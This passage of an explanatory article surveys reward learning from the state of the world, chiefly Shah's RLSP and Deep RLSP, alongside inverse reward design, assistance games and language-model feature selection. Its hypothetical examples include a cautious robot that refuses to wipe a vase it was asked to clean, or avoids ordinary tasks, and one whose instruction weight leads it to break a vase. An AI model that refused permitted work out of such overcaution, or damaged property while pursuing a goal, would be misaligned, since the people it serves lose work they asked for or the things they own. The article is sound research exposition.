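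A balanced pole is nearly vertical and nearly still, so its measurements are close to zero. If it leans by 0.02 in s0, AverageFeatures gives leaning a weight of 0.02. A perfectly upright pole then scores 0 and a pole leaning by 0.2 in the same direction scores 0.004, so the method slightly rewards falling over. s0 doesn't show that a pole won't stay up by itself. Deep RLSP can be used to infer this through the effort principle, because the pole falls in many of its forward simulations and stays up in the backward ones, but only if some feature captures that difference.

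The score of 303 is an average of three training runs with a standard error of 299, which is what one good run and two failures would produce. The result therefore shows that simulating the past can work on the pendulum, but not that it works reliably.

The researchers also tested whether Deep RLSP could copy behaviour that is hard to describe in a reward function. They used an algorithm that learns skills without supervision, and chose one skill in which the cheetah balances on its front leg and another in which it jumps. Since these skills have no true reward, the researchers judged the copies by watching videos. From a single state of the balancing skill, Deep RLSP learned the general behaviour, but the cheetah's head sometimes touched the ground and it did not balance very well.

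In all of these tests, the figure that learned from s0 had the same body as the figure that produced it, so the robot could use the learned policy directly. A household robot has a different body from Alice's and has to turn her preferences into its own actions. Lindner and colleagues think Deep RLSP is promising for learning constraints such as not breaking a vase, but their MuJoCo tests only tested imitation. They also think their simple way of learning features is unlikely to work in much larger environments or on real robots, and hope that better learned models of the world will help.

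### Cliffs without warning signs

AverageFeatures did well on the cheetah by copying what was there. Shah uses another example to show why copying fails as a general rule. A robot that doesn't know the dynamics can still look for repetition. It might notice many intact vases and no broken ones, and decide to keep vases intact. But most cliffs have no warning signs beside them, so the same robot might stop anyone from putting one up.

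A robot with an accurate model of the dynamics would treat intact vases and cliffs without signs differently. Vases break if people are careless, so keeping a house full of them intact takes some care. A cliff without a sign looks as it would if nobody had done anything, because signs appear only when somebody puts them up. The few cliffs that do have signs are much better evidence of what people want, because each sign took effort.

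Even this robot needs the right features. Suppose that five of 100 cliffs are beside footpaths, and only those five have signs. If the robot has a single feature for signs beside cliffs, and assumes that people had one chance to put up a sign at each cliff, it finds that they took 5 chances out of 100. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, this implies that putting up a sign is worth about −2.9 to them, so the robot leaves new cliffs unmarked, including one beside a busy path. With separate features for cliffs with and without footpaths, it finds that people put up signs at all five cliffs with footpaths and at none of the other 95.

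### Whether good features are facts or values

Shah expects a capable AI system to learn the dynamics as facts about the world, but he isn't sure whether good features are also such facts or closer to values. Some ways of dividing up the world seem so natural that any powerful system would probably find them, but they may seem natural only because people use them.

In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, Shah gives a reason for optimism. Machine learning can produce a program that detects a waterfall in a grid of pixels, even though he would have no idea how to write one. Similarly, a model trained on all the text on the internet may learn a concept of irony that designers could then use in a reward function. Shah was unsure whether the language models of the time had learned that concept, but he would not have been surprised if larger ones did. If systems learn human concepts by learning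 to predict text, designers may not have to write features by hand.

A system can have a concept without knowing that it matters. If it can recognise a broken vase, it can also recognise a vase that faces north, and it needs some reason to put the first on its list and not the second. Lindner and Shah mention a business card with a piece of gum on it, which might be rubbish or might have sentimental value. The gum is a physical feature that a camera can detect, but sentimental value depends on somebody's attachment to the card, so a robot can't measure it without already knowing something about what that person values.

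Acquiring concepts seems to be mostly a matter of fact, while choosing which ones a reward may depend on seems to be partly a matter of values. Human-written text contains evidence about both, so language models are useful here, but they can also supply other people's values instead of Alice's. If she cares which way her spoons face and most people don't, a list of features based on what most people care about will omit the spoons' direction. The robot will then have to attribute the trouble she took over them to some other feature, as it attributed the intact vase to the carpet.

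### Language models that choose the features

Recent work on learning rewards from demonstrations often uses a language model to decide which features matter. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) studies a robot arm that carries a mug past a person and a laptop. The state consists of 19 numbers, including the position and rotation of the arm's hand and the positions of the objects. Someone demonstrates a movement and gives an instruction, such as to stay away from the laptop. A language model then marks each number as relevant (mj = 1) or irrelevant (mj = 0).

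The simplest way to use these marks is to delete the irrelevant numbers. Hwang and colleagues instead add a penalty during training:

L_mask = E[ Σs Σj (1 − mj) · | r(s with number j disturbed) − r(s) | ]

The program adds random noise to each number marked irrelevant and checks whether the reward changes. The more it changes, the larger the penalty. If the mask marked cushions as irrelevant, the penalty would also discourage the degenerate reward for Alice's room, which drops from 1 to 0 if anybody moves a cushion.

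In simulation, a similar method that used the instruction but no mask needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. Deleting numbers worked when the masks were perfect but did badly with the language model's masks, probably because a wrong mark removed information the robot needed. A penalty does less harm when a mark is wrong, because strong evidence from the demonstrations can outweigh it. On a real robot arm, using the language model's masks reduced regret by 44.8% compared with the method without masks, and using perfect masks reduced it by 59.4%.

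The language model mostly made the less harmful mistake, marking irrelevant numbers as relevant. Given a clear instruction, it marked every relevant number, but about 21% of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", about 47% were irrelevant, and it also missed 9% of the relevant ones. When a language model first compared the demonstration with the shortest path, to work out what the person was avoiding, the share of marked numbers that were irrelevant fell to about 30%, but the share of relevant numbers missed rose to about 12%.

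A mask can only remove parts of a description somebody has already chosen. None of the 19 numbers records whether the mug is cracked, so no mask could make the robot take cracks into account.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features that a person's demonstrations failed to cover. Somebody teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup upright every time but pass the laptop at many different distances, either because the laptop doesn't matter or because the person was concentrating on the cup. In their model, the probability of a movement τ is proportional to

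exp( Σi βi · θi · φi(τ) )

where βi measures how much attention the person paid to feature i. If βi is zero, θi has no effect on the probability, so the demonstrations look the same whether the person ignored something important or had no preference about it. The robot therefore treats a feature that varies a lot between demonstrations as unresolved instead of giving it a weight of zero. To judge what counts as a lot, it compares the variation with simulated behaviour that either does or doesn't pursue the feature.

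RLSP's robot observes only one state, so it can't compare demonstrations. It could compare similar objects within that state, but the cliffs show why this is risky. Thirty glasses standing upright on a shelf vary as little as thirty leaves lying flat on a lawn, and the robot can tell only from the dynamics that somebody had to stand the glasses up.

Merker and colleagues also use a language model to remove irrelevant features, by asking it which ones a typical person would consider necessary for doing the task safely and successfully. Removing an apple or a fork from the list for carrying coffee is uncontroversial, but the question put to the model is about what people value.

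*Asking Smarter Questions* turns such judgements into a prior. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-covered features, resets neglected ones to a flat prior, and holds the weights of probably irrelevant ones close to zero. In simulated tests, the last step helped even on its own, because the demonstrations had produced spurious weights on irrelevant objects.

The same step would correct the third row of the carpet table. If a language model rated carpets as probably irrelevant, and the designer reduced the standard deviation of the carpet's prior from 2 to 0.2, the carpet weight would fall from 1.6 to 0.03 and the weight on broken vases would go from −1.6 to −2.6. The robot would go round the second vase. But if Alice's carpet were a fragile antique, the same prior would suppress a real preference. The step also would not separate energy from carbon dioxide, because people care about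 both.

Another approach is to make the features easy for people to inspect. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the reward as a computer program, and an evolutionary search improves the program until it accounts for an expert's behaviour. The method learned accurate rewards in tests that included MuJoCo and tasks on Android phones. A designer who read such a program could notice that it never mentioned vases, or that it rewarded one exact arrangement of the room. But to notice that a preference is missing, somebody still has to think of it, which Alice failed to do when she sent the robot to the purple door.

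In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) don't assume a form for the reward, because they doubt that people's true rewards in complex environments have any known form. They train a network on many examples of behaviour, each paired with the correct rewards for a sample of states, so that it learns to predict the reward of a new state directly from new behaviour. For Alice's room, the examples would be other people's rooms, with scores for how much those people would like various changes. The network could learn from these that nobody wants only one exact arrangement of cushions. But somebody would have to supply the scores, and if none of the scored states contained a broken vase, the network's predictions about broken vases would be guesses.

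## Adding caution, questions and written knowledge

A robot that has to guess what Alice thinks of broken vases would do less harm if it kept track of how uncertain its guess was. RLSP discards that uncertainty by returning a single number for each reward weight.

The sampling version of RLSP could preserve that knowledge. It starts from random weights θ and computes p(s0 | θ) · p(θ), which combines how well the weights explain the room with how plausible they were beforehand. It then computes the same product for slightly different weights. If the new product is higher, the program moves to the new weights. If it is half as high, the program moves with a probability of one half. Over many steps, the weights it visits form a sample from the posterior. The weight on broken vases would mostly stay below zero, while the quasar's weight would vary across the whole range the prior allows.

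In their trials, Shah and colleagues averaged the samples into a single value for each weight, which discarded the spread of the samples before the robot planned. They suggest that a robot could instead use the spread to plan cautiously. It could also ask Alice about weights that remain uncertain, or about weights that are certain but conflict with her instructions.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

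Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, built a robot that plans cautiously, although its evidence is a reward function that a designer wrote instead of the state of a room. The designer has dirt and grass in mind and forgets that the robot might meet lava. The robot treats the written reward as evidence only about the world the designer was thinking of:

P(θ | θ̃) ∝ P(θ) · exp( β θ · φ̃ ) / Z(θ)

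Here θ̃ is the reward the designer wrote, and φ̃ lists the feature totals that a robot following θ̃ would collect in the imagined world. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(θ) sums the exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, so that a θ does not become more probable just by rating everything highly. The imagined world has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and the weight on lava drops out of the calculation, much as the quasar's weight drops out of RLSP. The posterior for the lava weight is therefore as wide as the prior.

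The robot then draws a set of weights θi from the posterior and scores each path by the least favourable of them at every step:

score of a path = Σt mini θi · φ(st)

Averaging the samples would not help, because a robot that maximises expected reward acts exactly as if it were certain of the average weights. Taking the minimum once for the whole path worked less well, probably because a single sample then has to contain the worst case for every kind of terrain.

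Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the robot on maps with 5% lava. It reliably avoided the lava when it had a feature for each terrain, and did about as well when it had only 50 raw measurements per square. All the robots did worse when the designer wrote the reward in terms of a classifier's labels. The only labels were dirt, grass and target, so the classifier could easily label a lava square as a target.

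### Cautious plans for the quasar, the air and the dust

Suppose the posterior for the quasar's weight has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and the robot draws 20 samples. The lowest will typically be about −3.7. If the feature is 1 when the quasar is out and 0 when it is shining, putting it out scores −3.7 in the worst case and leaving it alone scores 0, so the robot won't put it out to gain a thousandth of a unit of electricity.

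Now suppose the designer chose a feature that is 1 while the quasar shines. Leaving the quasar alone scores −3.7 in the worst case, because Alice might hate quasars. Putting it out scores 0, so this time the cautious robot puts it out.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring rewards relative to a reference point. If the reference is the present state, a robot whose sampled rewards disagree will try to leave things as they are, regardless of how the designer defined the feature. This protects the quasar and the oxygen in the air, as well as the vase in the far corner, which the penalties on change already protected. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the samples.

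The present state is a poor reference point for things that move by themselves. The robot remains as uncertain about the weight on each position of Alice's toy train as it was under the prior, so every position except the present one looks risky. A cautious robot could therefore break the train to keep it where it is, as the robot with the deviation penalty did, unless it compared each plan with doing nothing rather than with the present state.

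Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot also avoids things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold. This would be a serious problem for a robot that inferred preferences from the state of the world, because people have never affected most of what surrounds them. A robot that was unsure about every pebble and insect would avoid even ordinary tasks, such as driving to the shop.

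Carbon dioxide is a harder case because the robot has partial information about its value. In the earlier example, the evidence fixed the sum of the weights on energy and gas at 4. If the prior for each has a standard deviation of 2, the posterior for the gas has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.4. Twenty samples will typically range from about −0.6 to 4.6. The robot won't release gas for its own sake because the weight could be negative, but it also won't remove gas from the air because the weight could be high. Energy from a clean source might be worth as little as −0.6, while burning fuel is worth 4 under every sample, so the cautious robot burns fuel.

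Caution makes the robot's behavior worse in the dusty vase example. The robot with the wrong dynamics was 92% confident that Alice wanted dust and 8% confident that she was indifferent, and it had ruled out her wanting the vase clean. Putting dust on her other vases is harmless under both remaining hypotheses, but wiping this one would do harm if she wants dust, so the cautious robot refuses to wipe it. Allowing for occasional mistakes by Alice would raise the probability that she wants the vase clean to about 0.2%, but 20 samples would include that hypothesis less than 4% of the time.

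### Adding what Alice asked for

Alice's instructions can also correct the inferred reward. RLSP adds the two together:

θfinal = θAlice + λ θspec

where λ sets how much the specified reward counts. The two tend to pull in opposite directions. The inferred reward favours keeping the room as it is, and Alice usually gives an instruction because she wants something to change.

Suppose the robot has wrongly inferred a reward of +3 for dust on the vase, and correctly inferred −2.6 for breaking it. Alice asks the robot to wipe the vase, which the specified reward scores as +1. The robot obeys only if λ is above 3, so the designer sets it to 4. On the next errand, walking through the vase would get the robot to the purple door one step sooner, which the specified reward also scores as +1. With λ at 4, that step is worth 4, which outweighs the 2.6 penalty, so the robot breaks the vase. No value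 of λ makes the robot both wipe the vase and leave it whole, because it leaves the vase whole only if λ is below 2.6.

Although centring the prior on the specified reward looks like a more principled way to combine it with the inferred reward, Shah and colleagues point out that this assumes Alice's own reward is probably close to her instruction. She has already arranged the room to suit herself and is now asking for a change, so her reward and her instruction will differ in a predictable way.

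They compared the methods in the vase, train and battery rooms, fixing λ at 1 and varying the width of the prior. A wider prior gives the evidence from s0 more weight relative to the instruction. They also added noise to the robot's planning, because a perfect planner often behaved identically under both methods. The results were very similar, with some evidence that adding the rewards is slightly more robust. Adding them also works when the two rewards use different features.

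With inverse reward design, the robot would interpret Alice's instruction more sensibly, taking the missing penalty for broken vases to mean only that she wasn't thinking about vases. Shah has suggested using the posterior from inverse reward design as RLSP's prior, and thinks the robot might then not need cautious planning. The two methods are hard to combine because inverse reward design needs a training world separate from the real one, while RLSP assumes a single world in which people have been acting. The existing test environments for inverse reward design don't include a person who has arranged them.

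In the 2020 dissertation, Shah treats the inferred reward as more provisional. The robot must maximise a reward that only the person knows. It studies the room to form a prior belief about that reward, then updates the belief as it interacts with the person. Researchers call this an assistance game. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) describes an experiment in which neural networks that learned to solve such a game began asking and answering questions, though nobody had programmed them to.

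*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. The assistant in these games observes the person's actions but not the hidden state of the world, which is roughly the reverse of RLSP's situation.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, argue more broadly for combining sources of evidence, which may correct one another's biases. They simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings, demonstrations and corrections, in ten environments. The most effective kind was generally a description of which kinds of behaviour are good. The state of the world was not one of the six, so the experiments don't show how well it would combine with the others.

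### When asking helps

Suppose the robot asks Alice whether she wants something. She says yes 98% of the time if she wants it and 1% of the time if she doesn't. The table shows how much one "yes" changes the robot's estimate of the probability that she wants it.

| What Alice wants | Basis for the robot's belief | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quasar to keep shining | No evidence | 33% | 98% |
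| A clean vase | Correct dynamics | 11% | 92% |
| A clean vase | Wrong dynamics, Alice sometimes slips | 0.2% | 15% |
| A clean vase | Wrong dynamics, Alice never slips | 0% | 0% |

One answer is enough for the quasar. In the third row, the robot concludes that Alice probably misspoke. It also had little reason to ask, because it was already 92% confident that she wanted dust. A robot that checks for conflicts with its instructions would discover the problem only if Alice happened to ask for a clean vase.

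A question also has to distinguish between the hypotheses that s0 supports equally. If the robot asks people whether they were glad to have burned fuel, they will say yes whatever they think of the gas. It has to ask whether they would prefer the same energy without the gas.

The robot must also know what to ask about. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) consider a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum without knowing that the city has a metro. Every route the tourist can imagine crosses the river and the city centre, so there seems to be no need to mention wanting to see them. A guide who knows about the metro may plan a route that misses both.

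Tulli and colleagues' robot starts with a set of models of the world that the user might have. It looks in each model for states that every route to the goal must pass through, and treats these as things the user may want but not mention. It then looks for a plan that includes all of them, and asks yes-or-no questions only if it can't find one. In simulated 8-by-8 grids, it needed an average of 3.2 questions, whereas asking about every candidate took 11.6 in three of the four environments and 3.2 in the fourth. Tulli and colleagues have not yet tested the method with real users.

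Oxygen fits this pattern well. Nobody who asks for a clean kitchen adds that the air should keep its oxygen, because every way they can imagine of cleaning a kitchen leaves it there. A robot using this method would first look for a plan that also leaves the oxygen there, and wouldn't need to ask. But this works only if the robot's description of the world includes oxygen and its set of possible user models includes one close enough to the user's own. The method also relies on the robot's own model to predict the results of its plans, so it wouldn't correct a robot that was wrong about dust.

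### What a language model can supply

The text used to train language models includes the facts that dust settles and that people need oxygen. A designer can use the first fact to correct the robot's model of how the world changes, and the second to set its prior about what people want.

In the dusty vase example, the dynamics matter most, because a sensible prior alone did not stop the robot from concluding that Alice probably wanted dust. Even with a language model that can explain dust, a robot could still make this mistake if the simulator it uses to reconstruct the past leaves dust out.

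A better model of the world's dynamics doesn't help the robot infer that people want oxygen in the air, because people didn't put it there. The robot has to learn this preference from what people have written about needing to breathe. It would also have to learn preferences about quasars from writing, though people have presumably written much less about whether they want quasars preserved.

RLSP could not learn this from the books in Alice's house, even though they are part of s0. Suppose she has left a note asking everyone to leave quasars alone. Writing it didn't change any quasar, so the weight she puts on quasars cancels out of her decision to write it, and the robot infers only that she wanted the note to exist. She may have meant it for the robot, but RLSP's model assumes she doesn't value anything that happens after s0. To learn about quasars from the note, the robot needs a separate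 model of how people's words relate to what they want.

Recent experiments on household preferences mostly give language models more than a single state. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* comes fairly close to state-based inference, because its only evidence is finished or half-finished arrangements. Each of 72 online workers arranged six sets of objects in an environment such as a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. The test was to put objects where a given worker had put them.

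ConSOR, a method that uses only the half-arranged scene, got 37% of placements right in familiar environments. A language model given one of the worker's earlier arrangements got 44%, and ContextSortLM, which uses a language model to combine the scene with all five earlier arrangements, got 59%. Some of the difference arises because ConSOR has no general language model. In crowded scenes, ConSOR misplaced about as many objects as the language model given one earlier arrangement.

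The workers had placed every object deliberately, so this setting was easier than a real house, where a distracted person may have left a mug in the fridge. The researchers warn that ContextSortLM is sensitive to such stray placements.

*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) tests such errors directly, using synthetic data in which a language model played 30 imaginary users. When two of the ten objects already in a scene were in the wrong place, ContextSortLM's accuracy fell from 24.3% to 22.9%. The accuracy of a small model trained separately for each user hardly changed, falling from 37.0% to 36.9%. ContextSortLM also tidied too much, leaving alone only 22% of the objects that the user wanted left unplaced, compared with 56% for the small model.

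Collin and Ayub combine the two by consulting the language model only when the small model's two best guesses are within 5 or 15 percentage points of each other, depending on the data set. On the 72 workers' arrangements, this raised accuracy from 59% to 61% while sending only 23% of the objects to the language model. Under this rule, a robot with no evidence about quasars would consult the language model. The robot with the dusty vase would not, because its two best guesses are 84 points apart, even though the language model could have provided information about dust.

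*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separates inferring a preference from acting on it. Its benchmark covers 290 household preferences, such as keeping perishable food in the fridge or wiping surfaces before putting things on them. A model gets three demonstrations by a simulated user, then a new room and a vague instruction, and has to name the preference that applies. The table gives the share of preferences that two models named correctly. GPT-5.5 received a written record of the scenes and actions, while Gemini-3.1-Pro received video.

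| Model and evidence | Placement and similar rules | Order of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with demonstrations | 92% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5, room and instruction only | 82% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, with demonstrations | 63% | 52% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, room and instruction only | 32% | 14% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the 82% to common sense about where things usually go, so it may not show success at learning from the room alone. Common sense isn't enough to determine whether a particular person keeps eggs in the fridge or the pantry. It is even less help with the order in which someone does things, which often leaves no trace in the room.

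They also counted the edits needed to correct each model's plan. On placement and similar rules, GPT-5.5's plans needed about 6.1 edits when it planned directly from the demonstrations, 2.4 when it first stated the preference in words, and 0.1 when the researchers told it the preference. So the model could act on a preference it knew, and its errors came mostly from failing to work out what the preference was. Gemini-3.1-Pro often left out washing the fruit, even after watching somebody wash it before cutting it. It was much more likely to include the washing if it first put the rule into words. Newer models may do better, but a robot that reconstructs Alice's past could similarly have the relevant fact and not use it.

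The Stored Household Item Challenge in *Break Out the Silverware* (2025) tests what a model can infer from the state alone, without any record of a particular user. The model sees a household scene and has to predict where people keep an item that isn't visible. Vision-language models did well at recognising visible items but badly at predicting where hidden ones were kept. The task requires knowledge of how households usually work, which would help a robot form a prior but would not tell it what Alice wants.

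### What Shah would use the method for

Shah wants robots to avoid some bad outcomes and to learn more about people's preferences without giving people extra work. He does not think a robot should maximise the inferred reward as if it were a full account of what people value, because people make mistakes, and a robot without a good model of those mistakes can't do better than the people it learns from. Such a robot would mostly leave the world as it is.

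He imagines the method as one part of AI systems that understand and follow ordinary human norms. He doesn't claim to know how it would lead to safe AI, and says the main contribution is the observation that the state of the world contains information about preferences.

Shah also compares RLSP with a much larger form of IRL, which would record many people's behaviour over months or years and infer rewards from all of it. He expects this to work better than RLSP over the same period because it has far more data. RLSP might cover a longer past more easily, but he suspects it would still do worse. One possible advantage of RLSP is that a reward that favours keeping the world the same might be harder for a powerful optimiser to exploit, though he thinks optimising either reward would turn out badly.

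Recordings would expose the mistake about dust, as watching Alice did, but people's choices would still give no evidence about quasars. The recordings would include what people say about quasars, but the robot would need a way to learn from speech.
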